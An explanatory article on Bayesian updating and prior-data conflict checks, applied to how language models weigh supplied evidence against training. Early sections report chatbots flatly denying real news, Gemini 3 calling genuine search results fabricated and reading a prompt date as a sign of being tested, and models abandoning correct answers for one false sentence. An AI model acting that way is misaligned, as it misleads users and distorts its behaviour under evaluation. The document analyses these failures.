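# When a model should trust supplied evidence over its own prior beliefs

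## The problem, and how Bayes' rule combines a prior with evidence

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can draw on both its training and its context for an answer. Training fits the model to a huge body of text that stops at some date. The context is the text the model is given when it answers, which includes the user's question and perhaps a document, a set of measurements or the results of a web search. Usually the two agree, or only one is relevant. How far the answer should move when they disagree is an old question in statistics, where an analyst's solid earlier knowledge sometimes conflicts sharply with new data.

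The *learned prior* is the probabilities a model gives to possible answers before it receives supplied evidence. *Supplied evidence* is whatever a user or a tool places in the context. A *knowledge conflict* is a disagreement between supplied text and a fact the model learned in training. *Deference* means moving the answer toward the supplied evidence. It is correct when the move is as large as the evidence warrants, but models sometimes move too far and sometimes not far enough.

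### Two opposite errors

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and denied both the invasion and the capture, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also rejected the premise and suggested that the user had run into misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

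What each system had in its context matters. Two days after the raid, CJR's partner, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, gave ChatGPT the same prompt, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center infers that no search ran on 3 January. It has to infer this because the companies do not disclose how their systems decide when to search. Marcus, who got better answers within a couple of hours, suspected a quick patch by OpenAI. If the Tow Center is right, the only evidence ChatGPT had was a question that assumed the raid had happened. It is less clear whether any search results reached Perplexity's model. A spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computation on it.

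So neither denial is a clean example of a model overruling good evidence. Google's Gemini 3 provides clearer examples. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used news articles and images from 2025 to try to convince it of the year, but it insisted that they were fabricated, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. It accepted the date only once it had access to live information, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from early 2026, quotes reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro generated with search results already in its context. In one passage, the model attributed reports of a second Trump term to "alternate reality or satire". In another, it took the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as a sign that somebody was running a test. Its final answers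 were still nearly always reasonable, so the conflict here wasted effort more than it reduced accuracy.

The opposite error is to abandon a correct answer because a false document contradicts it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, then reminded each model of its answer, added one confident false sentence with no source or argument, and asked again. On questions it had first answered correctly, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 98.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 93.2% of the time. Some of this may be the models doing what they think the prompt asks more than believing the sentence, because a sentence placed just before a question looks like material to answer from. A second test, on 100 questions, also suggests this. When the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the models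 to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%.

Chatbots do much better on ordinary news questions than these cases might suggest. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting over two weeks in February 2026. The top three scored between 93.7% and 95.6%, according to *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). But the summary also reports that robustness fell sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong, and a chatbot then has to decide which of its sources to doubt.

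### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far evidence should move a belief. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, defines the rule's standard terms for drug trials. The *prior* is the probability distribution for an unknown quantity before the study, the *likelihood* links that quantity to the data, and the *posterior* is the distribution after the rule combines the two. For a yes-or-no question, the likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given answer were true.

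The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. For a claim H and evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Writing the same line for "not H" and dividing one by the other cancels P(E), and what remains is

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

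The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Some invented numbers show how this works in the Maduro case. Say the prior odds that US forces had just captured him were 1 to 10,000, and say a user is 50 times likelier to ask about the capture if it happened than if it did not. The posterior odds are then 50 to 10,000, or 1 to 200, and doubt is the right response. The 50 is open to argument. A real raid sends a great many people to their chatbots with that very question, while hoaxes and pranks produce only a trickle, so the true ratio might be in the thousands, and at 10,000 the odds would be even. Now add search results from several news agencies, with a likelihood ratio of 100,000. Odds of 1 to 200 become 500 to 1. (Multiplying the ratios like this requires the pieces of evidence to be independent once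 the truth of the claim is fixed. Ten outlets that copy one agency count for little more than one.)

The same arithmetic shows why the flat denial was wrong. Training data that end in September 2024 would contain no report of a January 2026 raid whether or not the raid took place. The absence of a report therefore has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change the model's estimate of whether the raid happened. The model has grounds to say that the raid would be surprising and that it cannot confirm it, but not to say that it didn't happen.

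Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. A model's *prior weight*, the factor by which it multiplies its log prior odds when evidence arrives, is a simple measure of how it departs from this rule. Bayes' rule requires a prior weight of one. A model relies too much on its prior if the weight is above one and too little if it is below one.

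### Estimating a quantity

Many questions ask for a number, such as the average effect of a drug, and then the prior spreads probability over a range of values. Take a prior in the shape of a normal (bell) curve with mean m₀ and standard deviation τ. Then n observations arrive, each scattered around the true value with standard deviation σ, and their average is ȳ. *Precision* is one divided by the variance, so the prior has precision 1/τ² and the data average has precision n/σ². The product of two bell curves is, after rescaling, another bell curve. Its precision is the sum of the two, and its centre is their average weighted by precision:

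posterior mean = (m₀ × 1/τ² + ȳ × n/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

Multiplying top and bottom by σ² makes this easier to read:

posterior mean = (n₀ × m₀ + n × ȳ) / (n₀ + n), where n₀ = σ²/τ²

The prior behaves exactly like n₀ earlier observations that averaged m₀, so n₀ is called its *effective sample size*. It depends on how noisy the data are as well as on the prior. *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies*, a study of treatments for a form of Crohn's disease, gives a prior with a standard deviation of 1.70 for the effect of the drug upadacitinib against placebo. If σ is 3.5, this prior counts as between four and five patients. If σ is 8, it counts as 22, because each patient provides less information.

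The formula also describes *shrinkage*, the pull of an estimate away from the raw data and toward a prior value. The posterior mean lies a fraction n₀/(n₀ + n) of the way from ȳ to m₀. The prior value doesn't have to come from an earlier study. FDA describes the same weighted average for subgroups within one trial, where each subgroup's estimate is pulled from its raw result toward the overall result and becomes more precise.

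In the normal case, the fraction does not depend on how far apart m₀ and ȳ are. If the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the data average is 10 with a standard error of 1, the posterior mean is 5. That is five prior standard deviations from the prior mean and five standard errors from the data average. The posterior standard deviation is 0.71, the same as if the data had averaged 0.1, so the posterior is just as narrow when the prior and the data conflict sharply as when they agree.

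For a proportion, such as the share of patients who respond to a treatment, the usual prior is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), with mean a/(a + b). Its density is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, where θ is the unknown response rate. The likelihood of y responders among n patients is proportional to θʸ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʸ. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + y, b + n − y). The prior parameters act as "pseudo-counts", imaginary earlier patients of whom a responded and b did not. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) gives a + b as the prior's effective sample size. The shrinkage fraction is (a + b)/(a + b + n), the same form as in the normal case.

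The count depends slightly on convention. *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size* defines it more generally as the number of extra observations a vague prior would need to reach the same posterior. If the vague prior is Beta(1, 1), which is flat from 0% to 100%, the count is a + b − 2. Using a + b instead counts even the flat prior as two patients.

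### Five new patients

For example, an analyst might run a small trial with no control group. Earlier experience suggests that about one patient in ten responds to treatment, so the analyst uses a Beta(2, 18) prior for the response rate. Its mean is 2/20, or 10%, and its effective sample size is 20 patients. About 95% of the prior probability lies between 1% and 26%. Under this prior, the probability of a response rate of 60% or more is less than one in a million.

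Five new patients receive the treatment and three respond, a raw rate of 60%. The posterior is Beta(5, 20), with a mean of 5/25, or 20%. This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the raw rate, with weights of 20/25 and 5/25: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. The 95% credible interval, the range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, runs from about 7% to 37%, well below the observed 60%.

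There is a decent case for the 20% estimate. Five patients are very few, and a conventional 95% confidence interval for three out of five runs from 15% to 95%, so the new data do not rule out 20%. Starting from Beta(1, 1) instead of the original prior would give an estimate of 57% on the strength of three patients, and most clinicians would want more data before believing that.

The case against relying so heavily on the prior starts with how unlikely the result would be if the prior estimate were right. If the true rate were 10%, three or more of five patients would respond in fewer than one trial in a hundred. Even at 20%, this would happen in only about 6% of trials. The estimate also moves away from the prior slowly. If patients kept responding at 60%, it would take 20 of them to bring the estimate halfway, to 35%, and after 50 it would still be only 46%.

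How much weight the prior deserves depends on where the 20 came from. If it counts 20 real patients who had the same disease and the same treatment, the prior should outweigh the five new patients. If those patients had a different subtype of the disease, or if the 20 only reflects how sure someone felt, the formula gives the prior unjustified weight. A language model's learned prior comes with no count. It may rest on thousands of independent reports or on one error that many websites copied.

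### Three separate questions

The 20% mixes three questions that are better kept separate. One is whether the prior and the evidence conflict. *Prior-data conflict* means that the data would be very surprising if the prior were right. Statisticians have tests for it, but updating Beta(2, 18) doesn't include one. The calculation is the same whether there is one responder in five or five in five.

Another question is whether the prior or the evidence is wrong, and a surprising result alone doesn't settle it. In the trial, the earlier patients may have been the wrong comparison, the clinic may have counted responses too generously, or three patients may have responded by chance. Gemini's reasoning identified a real conflict between its search results and its prior, but treated genuine news as a simulation when its own training data were out of date. ChatGPT's denial made a similar mistake with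 the user, attributing the "confusion" to sensational headlines and social media.

Deciding whether the prior or the evidence is at fault does not settle how far to update. An analyst may conclude that the Beta(2, 18) prior describes the wrong patients and still not report a 60% response rate, because five observations are too few to support that estimate. Similarly, even when a document is probably wrong, a model should shift its belief somewhat toward the document's claim if the document is more likely to exist when the claim is true than when it is false.

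Bayes' rule can handle all of this in one calculation if the analyst builds in the doubts beforehand. The likelihood must allow for false or careless reports, and the prior must allow for the possibility that the earlier data are irrelevant. A mixture prior, which averages an informative prior with a vague one, is one way to build such a prior. The 20% from the plain Beta(2, 18) calculation is right only if the earlier patients are relevant and the clinic counted correctly.

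## Detecting that prior and evidence disagree

The ordinary update gives no warning when prior and evidence conflict. In the blog post *It's not "prior-data conflict"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman illustrates this with the normal example above, in which the prior is centred on 0, the data are centred on 10, and both have a standard deviation of 1. He writes that the posterior, centred on 5, "just pops out with no red flags". Yet under the prior, the probability of a value of 5 or more is about 3 in 10 million, and if the true value were 5, a data average of 10 or more would be equally improbable. The posterior's 95% interval, from 3.6 to 6.4, excludes the centres of both the prior and the data.

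### The prior predictive check

An analyst can detect a disagreement between prior and evidence by comparing the real data with the data the prior predicts. The prior gives a range of plausible true values, and each value would generate a range of possible data. Averaging the distributions of possible data, weighted by the prior probability of each true value, gives the *prior predictive distribution*, which describes the data the analyst expects before seeing any.

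In the normal case this takes one line. The data average equals the true value plus sampling error. The true value varies around m₀ with variance τ², the error varies around zero with variance σ²/n, and the variances of independent quantities add. So

ȳ ~ Normal(m₀, τ² + σ²/n)

The next step is to locate the observed average in this distribution by counting how many predictive standard deviations separate it from the centre:

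z = (ȳ − m₀) / √(τ² + σ²/n)

The last step converts z into a tail probability, the chance of an average at least this far from m₀ in either direction. In the example, the predictive standard deviation is √(1 + 1), or 1.41, so the average lies 7.1 standard deviations from m₀ and the tail probability is about 1.5 in a trillion. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026), a paper on software for documenting priors in clinical trials, also expresses such probabilities in bits, as −log₂(p). Here that gives 39 bits, as surprising as 39 heads in a row from a fair coin.

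The divisor needs to include the noise in the data. Suppose the data average is still 10 but its standard error is 10 instead of 1. The predictive standard deviation rises to about 10, z falls to 1, and the tail probability is 32%. The average is as far from the prior mean as before, but data this noisy are consistent with the prior. The update handles this case well on its own, giving a posterior mean of 0.1.

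### Which part of the data to check

The general form of the check comes from Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*. Box split the full model, meaning the joint distribution of data and parameters, into two factors:

p(y, θ) = p(θ | y) × p(y)

Box uses the posterior p(θ | y) to estimate parameters and the predictive distribution p(y) to criticize the model. His overall check is the probability that a dataset drawn from p(y) would have a density no higher than that of the observed data. If that probability is very small, the posterior is an estimate within a model that *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (Bailey and Box, 1980) calls "of questionable relevance".

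Box's check tests the prior together with the *sampling model*, the assumptions about how a given true value generates data. It can be badly misleading as a check on the prior alone. Suppose an analyst puts a flat prior on a response rate, treats 20 patients and records the outcomes in order. Ten respond. Under the flat prior, every count from 0 to 20 has the same probability, 1/21. But ten responders can occur in 184,756 different orders, more than for any other count, so each of those sequences is less probable than any sequence with a different count. Box's tail therefore contains only the sequences with ten responders, and its probability is 1/21, or 4.8%. At the usual 5% threshold, the check would report a conflict between a 50% response rate and a prior that favours no rate over any other.

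Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, remove this problem by restricting the check to a *minimal sufficient statistic*, the most compressed summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the unknown quantity. For independent patients with a common response rate, it is the number of responders. Evans and Moshonov prove that once this summary is fixed, the distribution of the remaining detail doesn't depend on the prior. For example, three responders among five patients can come in ten orders, all equally likely whatever the prior. The order therefore can't be evidence against the prior, but it can be evidence against the sampling model. If all the responders came in the first month, for instance, the response rate may have drifted.

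The tail probability is the chance, under the prior predictive distribution, of getting a value of the statistic that is no more probable than the one observed. With a flat prior on a response rate, it is always 1, so no count can conflict with the prior. With a Beta(5, 20) prior and ten observations, it is 0.0001 for nine successes and 0.74 for one.

The split also determines the order of the analysis. The analyst first uses the leftover detail to test the sampling model, then the summary to test the prior, and only then interprets the posterior. Bailey and Box recommend a similar sequence, starting with the residuals, which are the differences between individual observations and their average.

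Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, instead measure how far the data moved the analyst's beliefs. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of posterior to prior density, with the average taken over the posterior:

KL(y) = ∫ log[ p(θ | y) / p(θ) ] p(θ | y) dθ

A large divergence alone proves little, because good data should move a vague prior a long way. This check therefore compares the observed divergence with those produced by data drawn from the prior predictive distribution. The tail probability is the share of those divergences that are at least as large as the observed one. In the normal case, this gives the same answer as Evans and Moshonov's check.

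The divergence check depends on the data only through the posterior, so it avoids a problem with Evans and Moshonov's probability, which can change when an analyst re-expresses a continuous statistic, such as by taking logarithms. But with binary data, a flat prior fails one version of the divergence check when nearly all patients respond or nearly none do. For example, 40 responders out of 40 give a tail probability of 2/41, just under 5%. Nott and colleagues admit that this seems strange. They attribute it to a link between their check and the Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" choice, which puts more weight near 0% and 100% than the flat prior does.

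### The five patients

For the trial with three responders among five patients, the prior predictive distribution is

P(y) = C(n, y) × B(a + y, b + n − y) / B(a, b)

where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose y patients from n, and B is the beta function, which scales a beta density so that it integrates to one. With a = 2, b = 18 and n = 5 it gives these values:

| Responders | Probability | This many or more | Divergence from prior to posterior |
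|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 100% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 28% | 38% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 8.0% | 9.9% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.52 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 2.24 |

Both checks give the same tail probability for three responders, 0.018, because each extra responder makes the outcome less probable and the divergence larger. This is about twice what it would be if the true rate were exactly 10%, since the prior also allows for higher rates. Penn's software replaces the prior and the likelihood with normal curves, and in a sample this small its formulas give a different figure, 0.029.

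The 0.018 means that if the prior accurately described many such treatments, about 18 trials in 1,000 would still have three or more responders. It is not the probability that the prior is right. To judge whether the prior is wrong, an analyst also needs to know how well some alternative would have predicted the result. In *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019) build alternatives into the check by embedding the prior in a larger family and measuring how quickly the probability of the data rises as the prior moves into that family. If the prior moves by mixing in a little of a flat prior, the check depends on the ratio of the two priors' predictive probabilities. A flat prior gives three responders a probability of 1/6, ten times as much as Beta(2, 18) does. Other families give checks that are sensitive to other faults.

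### How little a few observations can show

With a 5% threshold, the Beta(2, 18) prior is very hard to contradict with one to five patients:

| Patients | Responders needed for a tail below 5% | Chance of this if the true rate is 30% | Chance of this if the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 9% | 36% |
| 3 | 2 | 22% | 65% |
| 4 | 3 | 8% | 48% |
| 5 | 3 | 16% | 68% |

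A single patient can never produce a conflict, because the prior gives a response a 10% chance. The chance of detecting a conflict falls between three and four patients because the required number of responders rises from two to three. If the true rate were 30%, the prior would be seriously wrong, since it gives rates that high a probability of only about 1%. A five-patient trial would still miss the conflict 84% of the time.

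Errors in the other direction are even harder to find. If the drug did nothing, none of five patients would respond, which is the outcome the prior makes most likely. At least 65 patients in a row would have to fail to respond before the tail probability dropped below 5%.

Passing the check is weak support for a prior. A five-patient trial passes 98% of the time if the prior is accurate and 84% of the time if the true rate is 30%. A pass should therefore raise the odds that the prior is accurate, relative to a 30% rate, by a factor of 98/84, which is less than 1.2. With a single patient, the factor is exactly one. Penn warns that conflict checks typically lack the power for accept-or-reject decisions and offers the measure in bits as a continuous alternative, although the software still uses a 5% threshold by default.

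More data help reveal a conflict, but only up to a point. Evans and Moshonov show that in the normal case, as the sample grows, the tail probability settles at a value that depends only on how many prior standard deviations the truth is from the prior mean. If the truth is 1.5 prior standard deviations away, the tail probability settles at about 13%. That is reasonable, since the prior allowed for such a value. *A limit result for the prior predictive* (Evans and Jang, 2011) proves a more general result of this kind.

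Large samples also make some conflicts harmless. Evans and Moshonov suggest comparing the estimate with the one a flat prior would give and ignoring the conflict if the difference is too small to matter in practice. In the five-patient trial, the most probable rate is 17% under Beta(2, 18) and 60% under the flat prior, so the conflict matters a great deal. If patients kept responding at 60%, the two estimates would come within five percentage points of each other after about 180 patients.

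### A conflict between two models

Gelman objects to the phrase "prior-data conflict" because data can conflict with a prior only through a model that links the data to the quantity of interest, and applying earlier knowledge to a new case also takes a model. Gelman's example is the "Mississippi miracle", a large rise in the state's fourth-grade reading scores after a change in education policy about a decade ago. National scores over the same period were flat and then fell. The prior information is a long history of dramatic gains in education that turned out to be artefacts of selection or data manipulation. That history is relevant only if the Mississippi policy is, in effect, a random draw from the same population of interventions. The test results are evidence for the policy only if they are unbiased measurements of scores that would have stayed roughly stable without it. Part of the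 dispute is over how many pupils the schools held back in third grade or earlier, because that changes who took the test.

The formula for z supports Gelman. Swapping the prior mean with the data average, and the prior variance with the sampling variance, leaves the tail probability unchanged. A conflict of seven standard deviations between 0 and 10 therefore doesn't show which number to distrust.

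To address this, Evans and Moshonov propose testing the sampling model before the prior, but this works only if the data contain more than the summary. Bailey and Box illustrate the difficulty with statistician Morris DeGroot's textbook example, in which ten observations average 4.20 and the prior mean is 2. The average and the spread both pass their checks against the prior. A test of the sampling model would need the individual residuals, but the book gives only the mean and the variance. Even complete data can hide a constant error. If a miscalibrated instrument adds two units to every reading, the average rises by two and the residuals don't change.

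Working out whether the prior or the evidence is at fault usually takes information from outside the calculation. An analyst can check where the prior came from. Nott and colleagues describe a prior based on an earlier experiment, where a conflict leads to an investigation that finds someone had misreported the earlier data. An analyst can also consult another source that doesn't share the suspected fault. With several sources, an analyst can compare each one with the rest, as *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) does for influenza severity, using hospital and intensive-care data split by age group. Even then, according to the paper, finding the exact component at fault and the reason for it often takes further investigation.

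In the five-patient trial, treating more patients at the same clinic would help rule out chance but not generous counting. Treating five patients at a second clinic, with assessors who have no contact with the first, would test for both. If three of those five also responded, the tail probability for six out of ten would be 0.3%, and an error in the prior would become the leading explanation. If none responded, the analyst would have more reason to audit the first clinic's records. A language model has one useful piece of information for locating the source of a disagreement, the date its training data end. That date was enough to explain why Gemini 3 treated news from 2026 as implausible.

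### What the check needs from a language model

To run the check on a language model, a tester needs the model's distribution over answers before it receives the evidence. If a question has only a few short answers, the tester can read their probabilities from the model's output. Otherwise, the tester can ask the question many times without the evidence in the context and treat the answers as samples from the model's prior. This is an imperfect measure of the prior, because the spread of answers also depends on the question's wording and on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. Asking the model for its prior after it has received the evidence is worse, because it may adjust the prior to fit.

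The rest of the check can be done by simulation. Chakraborty, Nott and Evans (2022), in *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference*, developed a version for scientific models that can generate data but have no usable formula for the likelihood. To check a language model, the tester would collect 1,000 response rates from the model, simulate five patients at each rate, and count how often three or more respond. If the true tail probability is 0.018, the estimate would typically be within about 0.004 of it. With 100 draws, the tester would have a 16% chance of seeing no group with three or more responders.

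This test is harder to apply to documents than to patients, because the tester also has to specify how often a document would make a claim if the claim were false. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 1 in 1,000 and sources get such questions wrong 5% of the time. The chance that a document supports the claim is then 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05, or 5.1%, and nearly all of it comes from false reports. This is just above the 5% threshold, so one supporting document doesn't count as a conflict. The chance that two independent documents both support the claim is 0.34%, which does count as a conflict. But pairs of false reports account for about three quarters of that figure, so the claim is still more likely false than true.

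Asking the model to describe its prior in words is much easier, but it loses information. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (Evans, Guttman and Li, 2017) shows how much an analyst has to add to such a description. Its example is a statement that a rate lies between two bounds with "virtual certainty". The statement supplies only the bounds, so the analyst has to take "virtual certainty" to mean, say, 99%, choose a most probable value, and assume a beta distribution to get the rest of the shape. Bounds of 25% and 75% with a peak at 50% then give Beta(12, 12).

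Those additions can change the result. Suppose a model's output gives the response rate as "about 10% on average, almost certainly below 30%". Beta(2, 18) fits if "almost certainly" means 99%, while Beta(1, 9), which has half the effective sample size, fits if it means 96%. Switching from the first prior to the second raises the tail probability for three responders from 0.018 to 0.027 and the posterior mean from 20% to 27%.

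An answer of "about 10%" could hide far more uncertainty. Sampling might show that the model answers 5% nine times out of ten and 60% the rest of the time, perhaps because it is unsure which of two diseases the question is about. The average is still close to 10%, but the probability of three or more responders is now 6.9%, which is above the 5% threshold for a conflict. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (Wang, Evans and Nott, 2025) handles vague statements from human experts by updating a whole class of priors and reporting the range of results. It also checks the class as a whole for conflict with the data. For a model that says only "about 10%", a class that covered every reading would include both Beta(2, 18), which conflicts with the data at the 5% threshold, and the two-disease prior, which does not.

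## Priors that give way when the data disagree

When a check finds that the prior conflicts with the data, the analyst has to choose a response after seeing the data. Alternatively, the analyst can choose, before seeing the data, a prior whose influence fades as the conflict grows. The ordinary Bayesian update then discounts the prior.

### Heavy tails

A normal prior can't give way when the data disagree because its tails are too thin. Ten standard deviations from the centre, its density is about 2 × 10⁻²² of the peak, so only extraordinarily strong data can move the posterior there. The Cauchy distribution has a similar hump in the middle, but its density is proportional to 1/(1 + θ²), which at a distance of 10 is still about 1% of the peak.

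In the earlier example, the prior is centred on 0 and the data average is 10, with a spread of 1 for each. The posterior mean depends on which of the two has heavy tails:

| Prior | Error in the data | Posterior mean | What gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 5 | Neither, so the result is a compromise |
| Cauchy | Normal | 9.8 | The prior |
| Normal | Cauchy | 0.2 | The data |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | 5 | Neither, so the posterior has two peaks |

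With normal data, a Cauchy prior pulls the estimate away from the data average less as the conflict between them grows. The pull is 0.7 when the data average is 3 and 0.2 when it is 10, whereas a normal prior pulls the estimate by 1.5 and 5. Cook (2010) proves in *Asymptotic results for Normal-Cauchy model* that the Cauchy prior's pull is of order 1/y when the data average y is large.

A Cauchy error model has the opposite effect. It allows for observations far from the true value, so the 10 counts as an outlier and the estimate stays near the prior. If the prior and the error model are both Cauchy, the posterior has peaks near 0 and 10, and its mean of 5 falls at the low point between them.

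When analysts choose the tails, they therefore decide in advance which source to trust in a conflict. Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, choose tails so that conflicts resolve in favour of the source they believe is more credible. Gemini 3's reasoning about news from 2026 resembles the third row of the table, because it allowed for fabricated search results but hardly at all for out-of-date training data.

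A normal prior makes a stronger claim about extreme values than most analysts who use it intend. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi point out that analysts may know a lot about the centre and spread of a distribution but very little about its tails. An expert can say that a response rate is probably near 10%, but has little basis for saying whether 60% is a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-billion possibility. When the data conflict with the prior, that difference determines the result. Fúquene and colleagues call the convenient, standard light-tailed priors "dogmatic".

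*Robustness Against Conflicting Prior Information in Regression* (Gagnon, 2023) traces the idea of heavy tails to Bruno de Finetti in 1961, and the formal theory to Philip Dawid in 1973, Bruce Hill in 1974 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979. The theory proves that as two sources move apart, one of them eventually stops affecting the posterior. According to O'Hagan and Pericchi's *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, the proofs don't yet cover models as complex as those in routine use.

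How heavy a prior's tails need to be depends on how the prior is wrong. Gagnon studies regression where the noise level is also unknown. In that setting, a prior from the Student family, which includes the Cauchy, keeps some influence on the posterior, though the effect is small in large samples. Gagnon also tests a density that matches the normal curve over its central 95% and then switches to much heavier tails. A prior with this density has no remaining influence on the posterior when it is centred in the wrong place.

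Neither of these helps enough if the prior is far too narrow. For example, if the data average is 3, reducing the Cauchy prior's scale from 1 to 0.01 lowers the posterior mean from 2.3 to 0.25, because so little of the prior probability then lies near 3. Gagnon's remedy is a prior whose tails stop falling. All of these results assume that the data are trustworthy.

### Mixing in a vague prior

A *robust mixture prior* gets a similar effect from two ordinary priors. One is informative and might come from earlier patients, an expert or a language model's guess. The other is vague. With a weight w on the informative one, the prior is

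π(θ) = w × π_inf(θ) + (1 − w) × π_vague(θ)

To update it, the analyst multiplies by the likelihood. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood times either component equals that component's own posterior times m, the probability that the component gave to the data beforehand. This is the prior predictive probability from the conflict check. The posterior is therefore a mixture of the two separate posteriors, and after rescaling the informative one has the weight

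w* = w × m_inf / (w × m_inf + (1 − w) × m_vague)

In odds form, this is Bayes' rule again:

w* / (1 − w*) = w / (1 − w) × m_inf / m_vague

Best, Price and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials*, explain the mixture as an average of two models, one in which the earlier data describe the new patients and one in which those data are irrelevant. The weights are the probabilities of the two models, and the new patients' data update them like any other probabilities.

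For the five-patient trial, put a weight of 0.8 on the Beta(2, 18) prior and 0.2 on the flat Beta(1, 1). The informative prior gave three responders a probability of 0.016 and the flat prior gave them 1/6, a ratio of 0.097. The starting odds of 4 fall to 0.39, which is a weight of 0.28. The two separate posterior means are 20% and 57%, so the estimate is 0.28 × 20% + 0.72 × 57%, or about 47%. If only one patient had responded, the ratio would have been 1.69, and the weight would have risen to 0.87. The same calculation for every outcome gives these results:

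| Responders | Estimate from Beta(2, 18) alone | Estimate from Beta(1, 1) alone | Informative weight after the data | Estimate from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 14% | 0.94 | 8% |
| 1 | 12% | 29% | 0.87 | 14% |
| 2 | 16% | 43% | 0.66 | 25% |
| 3 | 20% | 57% | 0.28 | 47% |
| 4 | 24% | 71% | 0.05 | 69% |
| 5 | 28% | 86% | 0.003 | 86% |

The mixture costs little when the prior is right. With no responders or one, it gives almost the same estimate as Beta(2, 18) alone.

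The 47% should not be reported on its own. The posterior after three responders has one peak near 18% and another near 60%, with a dip around 35%. Its 95% interval runs from 10% to 87%, far wider than the 7% to 37% from Beta(2, 18) alone. This width is appropriate because five patients can't settle whether the earlier experience applies. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, treat two strong peaks as a sign of an unresolved conflict. They divide the height of the lower peak by the height of the dip and suggest that a ratio above 2 can indicate strong separation; here the ratio is about 1.5.

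### What the mixture's answer depends on

The mixture's estimate is least stable when the conflict is moderate. Adding a third responder to the first two raises it by 22 percentage points, compared with 4 under Beta(2, 18) and 14 under the flat prior. The third responder also shifts weight from one component of the mixture to the other.

The starting weight matters most in the same region. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the estimate from 54% to 33% after three responders, but only from 18% to 13% after one and from 86% to 85% after five. Weru and colleagues find a similar pattern in simulations with 20 new patients and 15 external ones. Errors peak when the external average is about two of its standard errors from the truth, where the external data are misleading but the mixture still gives them weight.

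There is no neutral starting weight. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019), a software paper, interprets the vague component's weight as the probability that the earlier source is irrelevant. Analysts can debate that probability, but the data can't supply it. Best and colleagues suggest a *tipping-point analysis*, in which the analyst finds the weight at which the conclusion would change and judges whether that weight is believable. For example, if a response rate above 30% would justify a larger trial, the estimate after three responders exceeds 30% for every starting weight on the earlier data up to 0.96, so only someone almost certain that the earlier patients were relevant would reject the larger trial on this basis.

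The vague component also needs to be chosen with care, because widening it can increase the informative component's weight. Suppose both components are normal, centred on 0 and equally weighted at the start, and the informative one has a standard deviation of 1. The data average is 4, with a standard error of 1. If the vague component has a standard deviation of 10, the informative component's weight falls to 0.12 and the estimate is 3.7. If the vague component's standard deviation is 1,000, the informative component's weight rises to 0.93 and the estimate is only 2.1.

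Statisticians know this as the *Lindley paradox*. A prior that spreads its probability over thousands of units gives very little to any one place, including the place where the data landed. The informative prior predicted 4 badly, but the very vague one predicted it even worse. For a very wide vague component, the odds on the informative prior are approximately

w* / (1 − w*) ≈ w / (1 − w) × R × exp(−d² / 2v²)

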